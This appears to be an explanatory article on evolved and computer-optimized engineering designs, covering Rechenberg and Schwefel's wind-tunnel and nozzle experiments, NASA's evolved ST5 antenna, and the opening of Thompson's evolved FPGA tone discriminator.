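# Evolved and computer-optimized engineering designs that experts doubted

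## How does a computer come up with a design, and how does that differ from an engineer's way?

Evolved and computer-optimized designs are antennas, circuits, structural parts and other engineered objects whose shape or wiring comes from an automated search instead of a designer's drawing. A person still decides what the object has to do, writes a formula that turns its performance into a score (the fitness function), and chooses which features can vary. The search then generates many candidates and keeps the ones that score well. Engineers have used this method since the 1960s. The results include an antenna for NASA's ST5 satellites, a circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved on a reprogrammable chip, and many structural parts with unfamiliar shapes. Specialists doubted many of these designs when they first saw them. Some worked well anyway, and others scored well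 because of an error in the test.

Two kinds of search produced most of these designs. An evolutionary algorithm changes candidate designs at random and keeps those that score best. A gradient-based method calculates how each small change would alter the score, then adjusts the whole design to improve it. The evolutionary kind is easiest to follow in its earliest experiments, which involved no computer.

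### The hinged plate

In 1964 Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel were students at the Technical University of Berlin, with access to a wind tunnel in the afternoons. They wanted a way to improve a shape by experiment when nobody could calculate the flow around it. On 12 June they tested a plate made of six flat strips joined by five hinges, trying to fold it into the shape with the least drag. Oefelein (2015) reports in *Evolutionsbionik*, a German school paper that draws on Rechenberg's 1973 book, that each hinge had 51 settings, two degrees apart, so the plate could take 51⁵ = 345,025,251 shapes. They chose this plate because the best shape was already known to be flat and lying along the air stream, so they could check whether the procedure found it and how many trials it took.

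They folded the plate into a zigzag and applied two rules. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) gives the first rule as changing all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random. The second is to keep the new setting if it is no worse than the old one, and otherwise to return to the old one. According to the blog history *Evolutionary Computation Classics* (2006), the students made the random changes by throwing children's playing chips with a plus on one side and a minus on the other. In the simplest version, they threw two chips for each variable. Two pluses (probability 1/4) moved it up, two minuses (1/4) moved it down, and one of each (1/2) left it unchanged. Using more chips gave a wider spread of changes, with large jumps possible but rare.

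Each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next, so the gains accumulate and the search needs far fewer trials than blind trial and error. Beyer and Schwefel complain that opponents kept missing this. Some critics predicted that the procedure would take years, or even millions of years. That concern was reasonable for blind trial and error, since testing all 345 million shapes at one measurement a minute would take more than 650 years. Oefelein puts the average for the actual procedure at about 200 trials. *Evolutionary Computation Classics* rejects that figure and reports different numbers for two successive runs, but either way the count is far below 345 million. The blog also reports that the final plate was only nearly flat, because a search of this kind can't be more precise than its measurements, and the drag measurements were too coarse to separate flat from nearly flat.

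Oefelein describes a second run in which the students raised the front of the plate so that it met the air at 14 degrees. This time nobody knew the answer in advance, and the search ended with a gentle S-shaped curve.

### The loop in general

The plate experiment had one parent and one offspring at a time because there was one plate and one tunnel. Computers made it practical to keep a whole population, and the loop Beyer and Schwefel described for populations is still the basic one.

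Each candidate starts as a genotype, the string of numbers or commands from which the design is built. For the plate, it would be five hinge angles. The program begins with a set of parent genotypes. To make an offspring, it picks some parents and mixes their numbers, which is called recombination. The child can take each number from one parent or another, or it can get the average (Lindemann, *Evolutionsstrategien*, student slides from Dortmund). The program then makes a random change to the result, called a mutation. It builds the candidate in a simulation or in hardware, and the fitness function scores its behaviour. Once there are enough offspring, the selection step keeps the best as the next parents and discards the rest. The loop stops after a set number of generations or amount of computing time, or when the scores or the designs have stopped changing.

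Mutation introduces new variations. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, by Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, explains that recombination can bring together two beneficial mutations that arose in separate lines of descent, and can produce a child without a harmful mutation that one parent carries. Rather than discarding all candidates below a cutoff, the paper suggests ranking them and giving the top one twice the average number of offspring, with fewer for each rank below, so that weaker variants still have some chance of leading to better designs. It also warns against always keeping the current best candidate when evolving hardware, because measurements are noisy and a mediocre design with one lucky reading could stay at the top indefinitely.

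The form of the genotype, the coded description of a design, depends a good deal on human choice. If it lists every component separately, a symmetrical design can arise only when the two halves happen to evolve the same form independently, which is improbable. If it contains a description of one half and an instruction to use it twice, the design is automatically symmetrical. An evolved object may therefore look lopsided because of how somebody chose to encode designs, rather than because of the task.

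### Following the slope instead

Suppose a design has *n* adjustable numbers, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and a score *f*. The gradient is the list of slopes ∂*f*/∂*x*₁, …, ∂*f*/∂*x*ₙ, each of which measures how fast the score changes as one number changes and the others stay fixed. Together, the slopes give the direction in which the score improves fastest. A gradient method takes a step in that direction, recalculates the slopes, and repeats.

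On a physical test rig, the experimenter has to estimate the slope by measuring the current design, then changing each variable slightly in turn and measuring again. Each step therefore takes *n* + 1 measurements for *n* variables, or six for the hinged plate. If noise forces *k* repeats of each, the total rises to *k*(*n* + 1). Schwefel compared this gradient method with the random strategy in his 1965 diploma thesis, whose results *A Time Travel to the Early Theory of Evolution Strategies* summarizes. For two variables on an even slope, with step size *s*, the gradient method advances *s*/3 (about 0.333*s*) per measurement, and the random strategy averages about 0.342*s*. The two are practically tied here, but the random strategy's lead grows with the number of variables. It is also less sensitive to noise, because it depends only on which of two designs is better, whereas the gradient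 method uses the measured values themselves to set its next step.

The same thesis found that with steps of one fixed size, the random strategy could stall before reaching even a local optimum, a design better than all its near neighbours. Better designs were close by, but no available step landed on one. To fix this, Schwefel drew the steps from a continuous bell-shaped distribution of adjustable width, and evolution strategies have worked that way since.

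The random strategy beat both a gradient procedure and adjusting one hinge at a time on the plate. The other two methods kept getting stuck with the plate folded into an S.

The comparison assumes that slopes have to be measured one by one, so it doesn't show that evolution is better in general. When a program contains the equations for the physics, it can often calculate all the slopes together with little more computation than one extra simulation takes. A gradient method can then handle far more variables than random variation could. Topology optimization, which computes where to place a part's material within a given space, usually depends on calculating slopes this way. Evolution is most useful where slopes are unavailable or meaningless, such as when deciding whether to include a wire.

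### Schwefel's nozzle

A few years after the plate experiment, which had a known answer, Schwefel went to work at the research laboratory of the electrical company AEG on a problem whose answer was unknown. The task was to design a nozzle that would turn as much of the heat in pressurized hot water as possible into motion. Part of the water flashes into steam in the nozzle, and the mixture of slow droplets and fast steam is far from equilibrium and becomes supersonic past the narrowest point. No simulation of such a flow existed, so every candidate design had to be run on a test stand.

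TU Dortmund's *Optimization of a Two-Phase Nozzle with an ES* describes nozzles built from stacks of interchangeable conical rings, each 10 mm long, whose inside diameters matched where they met. The inlet was fixed at 32 mm and the throat at 6 mm. The genotype held the number of rings before the throat, the number after it, and the diameters at the joints. Mutation changed the diameters in steps of 2 mm, though the most likely outcome was no change. It could also make the nozzle longer or shorter by adding or removing rings. An added ring started as a copy of an existing one, imitating gene duplication in nature. As with the plate, each changed design was measured and compared with the previous one, and the better of the two was kept.

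Oefelein reports a stock of 330 rings, which could be combined into more than 10⁶⁰ different working nozzles. The experiments needed an oil-fired boiler that made five tonnes of steam an hour, and the cost sharply limited the number of trials. Schwefel and his colleague Klockgether ran about 200 generations, 45 of which brought an improvement.

They had begun with a Laval nozzle, the standard form, which narrows smoothly to a throat and widens smoothly behind it. The nozzle they ended with had an irregular profile, with bulges and constrictions along its length, and it does not look like something meant to let a fluid through quickly. Its efficiency was 80%, against 55% for the nozzle they started from. Those two figures come from Oefelein's account of Rechenberg's book. Lindemann's slides give a gain of 25%, which agrees if it means percentage points, and put the number of rings in the final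 nozzle at 27. (The slides name hot potassium as the fluid, but Schwefel's own account has hot water.)

People objected that the nozzle's shape was not optimal and that the method was strange. *Evolutionary Computation Classics* replies to the first objection that nobody knew the optimal shape, so nobody could say that this one missed it. That also means nobody could confirm that it was optimal, and Beyer and Schwefel call it only "perhaps optimal". The measurements did establish that, on that test stand, the odd nozzle converted much more of the heat than the conventional one. Bartz-Beielstein, Preuss and Reinholz note in *Evolutionary Algorithms For Optimization Practitioners* that researchers understood the shape only after further investigation.

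Nobody used the design in a rocket. A larger engine would have required repeating all the experiments, because the search had produced a good nozzle of only one size and no rule for designing others.

### What engineers do that a score does not ask for

An engineer's way of working is useful largely because it produces rules that carry over to the next case. Thompson and colleagues describe the main technique as divide and conquer. The designer splits a complicated system into modules, each with a known function, and keeps the interactions between them to a minimum, so that one person can work on the amplifier without thinking about the power supply. This rules out a great many possible designs, including all those in which every part affects every other.

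A transistor passes through every voltage between off and on, but designers of digital circuits treat it as a switch with two states because this makes the logic manageable. They then have to make sure that the in-between voltages never affect the result. Usually they add a clock, a regular signal that makes the parts of the circuit wait until all the voltages have settled. Much of digital design is about keeping real circuits within the conditions where the two-state description is accurate.

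Engineers add safety margins for similar reasons. They make a beam stronger than the expected load requires because the load, the steel and the calculation are all uncertain.

An evolutionary algorithm selects candidate designs only by their numerical scores. Two circuits with the same output get the same score, even if one is divided into modules and the other is a tangle in which no part has a separate function. Mutation changes connections regardless of their purpose, and if a stray interaction between two parts raises the score, selection keeps it. If the test applies only the expected load, extra strength doesn't raise the score. If the score also rewards low weight, the extra material lowers it, and selection removes the safety margin. An engineer who wants modules or margins has to write them into the genotype or the fitness function.

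Thompson and colleagues think that evolution may also benefit from some modularity, because a design in which every small change affects everything else is hard to improve step by step. They expect evolved modules to look unlike the ones people draw, though. They also found that evolution can produce some robustness even when nobody specifies it as a goal. Because mutations keep altering the designs, those that fail after the slightest change tend to lose out to those whose performance declines gradually. Where a mutation has the same effect as a hardware fault, such as a broken connection, the surviving designs tend to tolerate that fault too. A small circuit they evolved to steer a robot away from walls kept working when single bits of its memory were stuck at one value. This reasoning does not apply to heat or ageing, because no mutation has the same effect.

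### Real hardware or a simulator

Schwefel's method, in which every candidate is built and measured, is now called intrinsic evolution. This is slow and expensive for nozzles. In extrinsic evolution, a simulator scores the candidates and engineers build only the winners. Intrinsic evolution became practical for electronics with the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and connections are set by loading a string of bits, so each new genotype turns the same chip into a different circuit. Thompson evolved his circuit on an FPGA. Thompson and colleagues point out that simulating the hardware is likely to be slower than running it, and that a simulation detailed enough to capture the physics of the semiconductor often takes too much computation to be useful.

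Intrinsic evolution scores each candidate circuit on physical hardware instead of in a simplified model. The circuit therefore does not have to use its transistors as switches, and Thompson and colleagues thought this freedom could produce circuits that ordinary design cannot reach. The drawback is that each candidate is tested on one device on one test bench, so it can come to depend on a property of that device that the next one off the production line lacks.

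A simulator has the opposite problem, because it predicts behaviour from a simplified model of the physics. Its developers have to choose what to leave out, such as in-between voltages or slight differences between components. These omissions may do little harm for conventional designs, because engineers follow rules that keep the omitted effects small. A search that varies designs freely can reach designs where those effects are large, and the simulator will still score them. The difference between a design's score and the performance of the finished object is called the reality gap. Engineers can measure it only by building the winning design and testing it, as NASA's engineers did with the ST5 antenna after evolving it in simulation.

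## How was NASA's ST5 antenna evolved, and what did testing show?

Space Technology 5 (ST5) was a NASA mission of three satellites, each about half a metre across and 25 kg in weight, that measured the Earth's magnetic field for three months in 2006. Its main purpose was to test new components for small spacecraft. Each satellite needed two radio antennas, one on the top deck and one on the bottom. NASA hired the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University to supply them, and the engineers there designed a quadrifilar helix, which is four wires wound around a common axis. Meanwhile, Jason Lohn's group at NASA's Ames Research Center independently tried to evolve an antenna for the same job.

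Derek Linden, a member of the group, had been evolving wire antennas since the 1990s. In 1997 he and Edward Altshuler published a design for a modified upright wire antenna meant to cover the whole sky above it, and he finished a doctoral thesis at MIT on the automated design of wire antennas. One of the two algorithms used for ST5 came out of this earlier work. The work also led to the decision, made by a person before any evolution began, to look for a bent wire with four identical arms.

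### What the antenna had to do

*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) sets out the requirements for the orbit NASA first planned, a long ellipse reaching about 35,000 km from the Earth. The antenna had to transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at 7,209 MHz, weigh less than 165 g and fit inside a cylinder 15.24 cm (six inches) wide and high. The difficult requirements were for its gain and its match with the cable.

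Gain compares the power an antenna sends in one direction with what an imaginary isotropic antenna, which radiates equally in all directions, would send there. Engineers give it in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so 0 dB means equal power, 3 dB about double and −5 dB about a third. The ST5 figures are in dBic, where "ic" means the imaginary antenna is isotropic and circularly polarized. The electric field of a circularly polarized wave turns like a corkscrew as the wave travels, which suits a spinning satellite because the signal doesn't fade and return as the satellite turns.

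ST5's antenna needed a gain of at least 0 dBic at every angle from 40° to 80° from its axis, all the way around. The ST5 papers call this the elevation angle, but 0°, the zenith, points straight out from the deck, and 90° is level with the deck.

The match with the cable has its own measure, the voltage standing wave ratio or VSWR. If the antenna does not accept all the power that arrives, some of the wave bounces back and interferes with the outgoing wave, which makes the voltage high at some points along the cable and low at others. VSWR is the highest voltage divided by the lowest, so a perfect match has a VSWR of 1. ST5 required less than 1.2 when transmitting and less than 1.5 when receiving. For a VSWR of *S*, the reflected share of the voltage is (*S* − 1)/(*S* + 1), and power goes with the square of voltage. At the transmitting limit this gives

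((1.2 − 1)/(1.2 + 1))² = (0.2/2.2)² ≈ 0.008,

so about 0.8% of the power comes back. At the receiving limit of 1.5 the figure is 4%.

Lohn's group thought it was hard to combine circular polarization over a wide range of angles with a good match at two frequencies about 16% apart, though a simple antenna can meet any one of these demands.

NASA also issued a second, "desired" pattern, with 0 dBic at 40°, 2 dBic at 80° and 4 dBic at 90°, because the Earth would often be close to level with the satellites' decks. The mission's managers were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to this pattern than to the formal requirement, and the contractor designed the helix accordingly. This matters when judging later claims about which antenna was better.

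### Two ways to describe a bent wire

Both algorithms evolved a single arm. The program then made three copies, turned by 90°, 180° and 270°, and joined all four to a short vertical feed wire.

In the simpler algorithm, the genotype was a list of 12 numbers, which were the *x*, *y* and *z* coordinates of the end of each of an arm's four straight segments. Mutation shifted a number by a random amount drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 10% of the permitted range. The population was 50 antennas, half of which survived from one generation to the next. A run stopped after 100 generations, or sooner if the best score had not improved for 40 generations or the average score had not improved for 10.

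The other algorithm used a tree of commands, modelled on LOGO, a teaching language in which children steer a drawing "turtle" around a screen. The command forward(length, radius) adds a straight piece of wire and moves the current position to its far end. The commands rotate-x, rotate-y and rotate-z change the heading by a given angle. Here is a two-command program from the 2003 paper:

rotate-z(0.523598776), forward(1.0, 0.032)

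The arm starts at the top of the feed wire, at the point (0, 0, 0.4) in centimetres. The first command turns the heading by 0.5236 radians, or 30°, about the vertical axis. The second adds a wire 1 cm long and 0.032 cm in radius. If the heading was horizontal to begin with, along *x*, the wire ends at (0.866, 0.5, 0.4), and the four copies make a cross of horizontal spokes. (The paper gives the initial heading as vertical, but a turn about the vertical would then change nothing.)

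When two commands are directly below the same forward command in the tree, the arm forks at that point. The list of coordinates could not represent a fork. This algorithm ran with a population of 200.

The evolved trees contained redundant commands. Two rotations are enough to point a wire in any direction, but the genotype of the best branching antenna had strings of up to a dozen. The extra commands did not worsen the score, so there was no selection pressure to remove them.

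### The score

For the branching antennas the fitness function was a product of three factors, and lower was better:

*F* = VSWR × gain × outlier

The VSWR factor is the product of two adjusted VSWRs, one for each frequency. Any value below 1.1 counts as 1.1, so going lower doesn't improve the score. If the VSWR is above 1.15 for transmitting or 1.25 for receiving, the program adds twice the excess to it. An antenna exactly at the limits of 1.2 and 1.5 therefore gets 1.3 × 2.0 = 2.6, while one with a VSWR of 1.1 or less at both frequencies gets 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21.

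To calculate the gain factor, the program checks the pattern at 5° intervals, in about 800 directions. The factor starts at 1, and each direction with a gain below 0.5 dBic adds a tenth of its shortfall. The outlier factor also starts at 1, and each direction below roughly 0 dBic adds 0.1, regardless of the size of the shortfall.

Suppose an antenna has a perfect impedance match but a gain of only −0.5 dBic in twenty directions. Each is 1 dB short of the target, so the gain factor is 1 + 20 × 0.1 = 3. The outlier factor is also 3, so the total is 1.21 × 3 × 3 = 10.9, nine times worse than the best possible score. Each factor has a minimum value, so a very good match cannot make up for a poor radiation pattern.

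The coordinate algorithm used a cruder score, the sum of the squared shortfalls below 3 dBic in every direction between 40° and 80° at both frequencies. The score did not include VSWR.

All the scores came from a simulator, the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, version 4 (NEC4). It divides the wires into short segments, solves for all their currents together, and adds up the waves those currents produce. According to a 2004 NASA announcement carried by SpaceNews, the first design took about 10 hours on a network of 120 personal computers, and the software examined millions of candidates. A single run of the coordinate algorithm evaluates at most 5,000 antennas (50 per generation for 100 generations), so the millions must come from many runs.

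### Allowing for an imperfect simulator

NEC4 modeled the satellite's deck as an endless flat sheet of metal, because the real deck was 13 to 15 wavelengths across and including it in every calculation would have been too slow. Lohn's group later recalculated the promising designs on a sheet with the deck's true shape and size.

They also set gain targets above the mission's requirement of 0 dBic, so the finished antenna could still pass if the simulator slightly overestimated its performance. The target was 0.5 dBic for the branching algorithm, explicitly to allow for simulation errors, and 3 dBic for the coordinate algorithm.

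The program also allowed for manufacturing errors, since bending and soldering wire never produces exactly the intended angles. It scored each branching antenna several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire radii, and kept only the worst score. This penalized designs that worked only at one exact set of angles. Lohn and colleagues found that antennas evolved with this added noise also tended to work over a broader range of frequencies.

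According to a 2008 article by Lohn, Hornby and Linden in *AI EDAM*, the group ran the best candidates from a later round of designs through a second simulator, WIPL-D, before choosing which to build. A design that relied on a fault found only in NEC4 would probably have scored badly in WIPL-D. The two programs use the same general method, though, so the check was only partly independent.

The group then built the best antenna from each algorithm and measured them at Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, which was building the satellites. They used an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves so that the instruments pick up only what comes directly from the antenna. The branching antenna, ST5-3-10, showed the gain the mission needed, about 2 to 4 dB over a wide range of angles. Lohn and colleagues declared it "100% compliant" with the requirements, but the prototype's measured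 VSWR was slightly above the limits. They attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that correcting it would bring the values within the limits, which may well be right.

### A new orbit

ST5-3-10 never flew. During the antenna's qualification tests, the mission lost the orbit the antenna was designed for. *Space Technology 5* (Carlisle, Webb and Slavin, 2004) gives the Goddard mission team's account of the change. ST5 was supposed to travel as a secondary payload on a large rocket, but no such launch was available. NASA moved it to its own small rocket, a Pegasus XL, which could not reach the old orbit. The new orbit passed over the poles at altitudes between 300 and 4,500 km.

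In this orbit, the highest point moved gradually over the southern hemisphere, and the station with the best view of the satellites was McMurdo in Antarctica. Its 10 m dish had about a twelfth of the collecting area of the 34 m dishes in the original plan. The satellites would also need to communicate through the zenith of their antennas, which the old requirement did not cover, so NASA added a requirement for a gain of at least −5 dBic from 0° to 40°.

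No antenna with four identical arms could meet this requirement. Opposite arms carry equal currents whose horizontal parts point in opposite directions, so their waves cancel along the axis and leave a null (a direction with practically no signal) at the zenith. Every antenna the program could describe had this symmetry, so further evolution within the same scheme could not have helped.

The contractor's helix also had a problem, a sharp dip in gain at the zenith, according to Carlisle and colleagues. The helix could still work with the 34 m dishes, but its performance with McMurdo's smaller dish would have been unacceptable.

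In a 2006 paper, Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe how the Ames group dropped the four-way symmetry and evolved a single arm. The group also stopped using branches because it had found branching antennas hard to make precisely enough. In the score, it replaced the outlier factor with a smoothness factor, based on how much the gain varied around the antenna at each elevation. A spinning satellite needs an even pattern, or its signal rises and falls with every turn.

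The gain factor changed more, with each elevation now having its own target and weight. From 0° to 80° the target was 2 dBic. The penalty was one point for each decibel missing between 2 and 0 dBic, and three points for each further decibel below 0. The program then multiplied the total by the weight for that angle. At the transmitting frequency, the weight peaked at 4.0 for 70° and was only 0.4 at the zenith. At 70°, a gain of 1 dBic therefore added a penalty of 1 × 4 = 4, and a gain of −1 dBic added (2 + 3) × 4 = 20. At the zenith, a gain of −1 dBic added only 5 × 0.4 = 2. Through these weights, human judgement about which directions mattered strongly influenced the resulting shape.

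Within about four weeks of the change, the group had evolved two new antennas and built prototypes of both. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2005) report in *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna for NASA's Space Technology* that both performed acceptably. The one chosen for flight, ST5-33.142.7, met the new specification when measured in the Goddard chamber. It is a single wire with several sharp bends and no visible regularity. Carlisle and colleagues compared it to "a small tree made from a bent paper clip", and antenna specialists had doubts about shapes like this.

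The change of orbit also gave the evolved antenna a larger role in the mission. Carlisle's team had planned to carry evolved antennas only as a backup and demonstration, on one or two of the satellites, with between a tenth and a hundredth of the helix's share of the signal. They now decided to put one on every satellite and connect it on equal terms with the helix, partly because nobody had yet built the flight versions and a redesign was still cheap.

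### On the mock-up and in orbit

A satellite sends through both of its antennas together, so the pair matters more than either one alone. The Ames group mounted pairs on a mock-up of the satellite and measured their efficiency, the share of the supplied power that leaves as radio waves. Linden and colleagues give these results:

| Antennas on the mock-up | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two contractor's helices | 38% |
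| One helix and one evolved antenna | 80% |
| Two evolved antennas | 93% |

ST5's amplifier produced 1.5 watts. Ignoring losses elsewhere, two helices would radiate about 0.57 watts of that, and two evolved antennas about 1.4 watts. Much of the difference probably comes from the helix's matching network, a circuit board of small components that matches the antenna's electrical properties to those of the cable but absorbs power. The evolved wire matches the cable without one, so an engineer can solder it directly to the connector above a flat aluminium plate. Carlisle and colleagues also put the evolved antenna's efficiency above 90% and attribute this to the lack of a matching network.

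The 80% measured for the mixed pair is harder to explain. If the power had divided equally, and each antenna had radiated the same share as it did beside its twin, the mixed pair would have come to about 66%. The division of power or the interaction between the antennas therefore probably also played a part, so the percentages describe whole arrangements rather than single antennas. The radiation patterns that the group published from the mixed pair also belong to another evolved design, ST5-104.33, rather than to the one that flew.

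A Pegasus rocket launched the three satellites on 22 March 2006, and NASA finished shutting them down on 30 June. Each satellite carried the mixed pair of antennas. *Space Technology 5*, Carlisle and Webb's later report on the flight, describes a helix facing south and an evolved antenna facing north. North was the useful side for McMurdo, because a satellite high above the southern hemisphere has the Earth to its north.

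These antennas were the first evolved hardware in space. Carlisle and Webb write that the mission used them extensively and that they "performed very well". This is good evidence, from people who depended on the antennas, that they survived launch and worked in a vacuum for three months. It doesn't show how much better or worse they performed than the helices on the other side, which would have required comparing the two in orbit.

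### Was it better than the engineers' antenna?

Most published comparisons of the evolved antenna with the contractor's helix come from the team that evolved it, and the team's accounts differ. In 2004, Lohn, Hornby and Linden entered the antenna for a prize for computer-produced results that compete with human work. In the entry's abstract, they called the first evolved antennas "comparable in performance" to the contractor's. Later in the entry, they wrote that the contractor's antenna "did not meet the mission requirements" and that the evolved one did. In *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) wrote that both of those first antennas "outperformed" the hand-designed one.

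The claim about the requirements is accurate but leaves out context. The 2003 paper by Lohn and colleagues says the helix didn't strictly meet the formal gain pattern, but that it achieved high performance and the managers accepted it. The contractor had aimed for the pattern the customer preferred, with the most gain between about 75° and 90°, while ST5-3-10 had a more even pattern between 40° and 80°. Which is better depends on which of NASA's two specifications one uses, so "comparable" seems the fairest word for that first round. The evolved prototype also missed a requirement on a strict reading, since its measured VSWR was over the limit.

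In the second round, the two antennas were designed for different orbits. Carlisle and Webb confirm that the helix flew with the beam shape its designers had developed for the original orbit, while the Ames group had evolved a new antenna for the new polar orbit. The helix's weakness at the zenith had not mattered in the original orbit. Comparing the two patterns in the polar orbit therefore can't show that the contractor's engineers would have failed at the new task.

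The difference in efficiency is more certain, because a matching network wastes power in any orbit. The evolved antenna also has fewer parts and is easier to build, and the mission team, which had no stake in the algorithm, agreed with the evolvers on both points. But the comparison is with one particular helix, so it does not rule out a simple and equally efficient antenna designed by hand.

Lohn's group estimated that the first evolved prototype took three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix. That estimate leaves out the software, which took two years to develop, according to the announcement in SpaceNews. The second antenna is better evidence that the method is fast, because the software already existed. The group had to change little except the fitness function and the type of antenna, and it had a tested design within a month. Carlisle and Webb call this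 rapid and inexpensive redesign the most significant advantage.

*JEM Engineering Builds Antenna for Space*, a 2006 announcement in Microwave Journal from the company that employed Linden, quotes Victor Sank, who was in charge of communications for ST5. The announcement was promotional, but Sank was the customer. He said that the evolved antennas had "better design properties" than those originally specified, and that the team would have asked for evolved antennas in all six positions if it had known about the idea earlier.

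These results don't show that evolution was necessary. Lohn and colleagues wrote in 2003 that they had not tried to compare their algorithms with each other or with other search techniques, because they only wanted an antenna that met the requirements. Another search method might have found an equally good bent-wire antenna. The evolved antenna was the better of NASA's two options for the polar orbit, but the comparison was too uneven to show much about whether automated design is better than human design.

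### Antennas after ST5

The Ames group next turned to TDRS-C, a planned NASA communications satellite that would relay signals from other spacecraft. It was to carry an array of 46 small antennas, each with a gain of at least 15 dBic straight ahead and 10 dBic out to 20° on either side. The group started from the Yagi, a row of rods like a rooftop television aerial, and replaced each rod with a cross. The genotype was a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the program converted into the antenna's overall height and the spacing and sizes of the crosses. An evolutionary algorithm did part of the search, and a hill-climber, which works on a single design as in the hinged-plate experiment, did the rest.

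The original plan called for two types of antenna, one that only received and one that also transmitted. The search found a single design that could do both jobs. Linden and colleagues report that they built one and that its laboratory measurements agreed well with the simulation. The TDRS-C antenna seems not to have gone beyond laboratory testing. In *Comm for Small Sats*, Kuroda, Allard and colleagues (2014) trace the evolved antennas that reached space, from ST5 to two missions launched in 2013, and neither of those two was a TDRS satellite.

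One of the two was IRIS, a solar observatory. The other was LADEE, which orbited the Moon and studied its thin atmosphere until April 2014. LADEE relied on evolution far more than ST5 had, because all three of its antennas were evolved and it had no conventional antenna to fall back on. One antenna concentrated its signal in a particular direction, and the other two covered nearly all directions. *Automated Synthesis of a Lunar Satellite Antenna System* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2015), again written by the designers, reports 65% more coverage for sending data to the Earth and 44% lower cost than the conventional antennas NASA had considered.

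Before launch, Kuroda and colleagues, who worked on LADEE's communications, listed the antennas as an accepted risk because the designs had never flown. The antennas worked without problems. Early in the mission, the team tested the antenna patterns in flight and found the gain slightly shifted from their model's prediction. The shift made no practical difference, largely because the team had designed the system for 18 m ground dishes and mostly used 34 m ones, which left plenty of signal strength to spare.

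## How did an evolved circuit tell two tones apart without a clock?

NASA's antennas existed only in a simulator until they were built, but Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit in the mid-1990s without using a simulator. He ran every candidate on a real chip and scored it from the voltage at one of the chip's pins. His 1996 paper, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, presents the experiment as the first to evolve an FPGA's configuration directly on the chip. The circuit worked, but even after years of study nobody could fully explain how.

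### The task

The circuit had one input and one output. The input received a square wave, a voltage that alternates abruptly between low and high, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. Thompson chose this task as a first step towards pattern recognition. Such a circuit could, for example, decode data sent down a telephone line as two alternating tones.

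The task is trivial with ordinary parts. *Creatures from primordial silicon*, a New Scientist article on the work (Davidson, 1997), explains that a designer would count a clock's ticks between one peak of the wave and the next, because the slower tone gives ten times as many. A resistor and a capacitor attached to the chip would also work, because the capacitor takes a predictable time to charge through the resistor, which the circuit could compare with the time between peaks.

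Thompson allowed neither. The circuit had to consist of 100 logic cells, each of which passes a signal on within a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second). One cycle lasts 0.1 milliseconds for the faster tone and 1 millisecond for the slower one. If each cell takes 5 nanoseconds, a signal runs through all 100 cells in a row in half a microsecond, which is only 1/200 of the faster tone's cycle. The circuit had to measure intervals tens of thousands of times longer than one cell's delay.

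"Many people thought this would not be possible," Thompson writes, without naming them. Cells joined in a ring can act as a clock by passing a signal around it repeatedly, but according to Davidson, Thompson reckoned that such a clock would take far more than 100 cells, so this approach seemed unworkable.

### Running every candidate on the chip

The chip was a pre-release version of the Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with a grid of 64 × 64 cells. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of it and set the remaining cells to a constant value. Each cell exchanges signals with its four immediate neighbours. It can combine two incoming signals by a logical rule such as AND or OR, or act as a multiplexer, using one signal to choose between two others. It can also pass a signal straight across while it computes something else, so one cell can serve as both a gate and a wire.

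Eighteen bits of memory set the behaviour of each of the 100 cells in the experiment, so the genotype was a string of 1,800 bits. That allows more than 10⁵⁴¹ configurations. On many chips, a random string could connect two outputs to each other and damage the device. This cannot happen on the XC6216 because all its internal connections run in one direction only, so the program could load any string.

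The first population was 50 random strings. In each generation the program copied the best one unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. In 70% of cases it cut two parents' strings at the same random point and joined the beginning of one to the end of the other. It then flipped bits at random, 2.7 per string on average. Copying the best string looks odd, since Thompson and colleagues had warned against it only months earlier. But the program seems to have retested the copy in each generation, in which case one lucky reading would not have kept it at the top for long.

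To test a candidate, the program reset the chip, loaded the string and played ten bursts of sound, each half a second long. Five were at 1 kHz and five at 10 kHz, in a new random order every time and with no gaps. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage over each burst and gave one reading per burst. If Σ₁ is the sum of the five readings for the 1 kHz bursts and Σ₁₀ the sum for the 10 kHz bursts, the score was

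fitness = (1/10) × |*k*₁Σ₁ − *k*₂Σ₁₀|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. A circuit could go high for the slow tone and low for the fast one, or the other way round, and get the same score. Thompson chose this because a task with more solutions is easier to solve.

The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ are 1/30730.746 and 1/30527.973. They differ by less than 1%, but the experiment would not have worked without them. The simplest circuit connects its input directly to its output. Its output is high half of the time whichever tone is playing, so the two sums should be equal. In practice, the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two frequencies. With both constants set to 1, this useless circuit earned a small positive score, and the search got stuck on it. Thompson adjusted the constants until the circuit scored zero.

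The score also had to reward very small improvements. In earlier attempts, Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage separating a logical 0 from a logical 1, and those attempts failed. With the integrator, a circuit scored better than its rivals if its output was high for slightly more of the time during one tone than during the other.

Testing 50 candidates for five seconds each over 5,000 generations comes to 1.25 million seconds, or about 14 and a half days. Thompson's whole run lasted two to three weeks.

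### From a flat line to two clean levels

An oscilloscope on the output pin showed the signal from the best circuit of each generation. In the first generation, that circuit put out a constant 5 volts regardless of the tone and scored above zero only because of measurement noise. None of the 50 random circuits showed any ability to tell the tones apart.

After 220 generations, the best circuit was more or less copying its input, but its output had a fast ripple during the high half of the wave, visible as a blurred thickening of the line. The ripple was faster than the chip can switch between 0 and 1, so the voltage oscillated slightly below its normal high level without reaching low.

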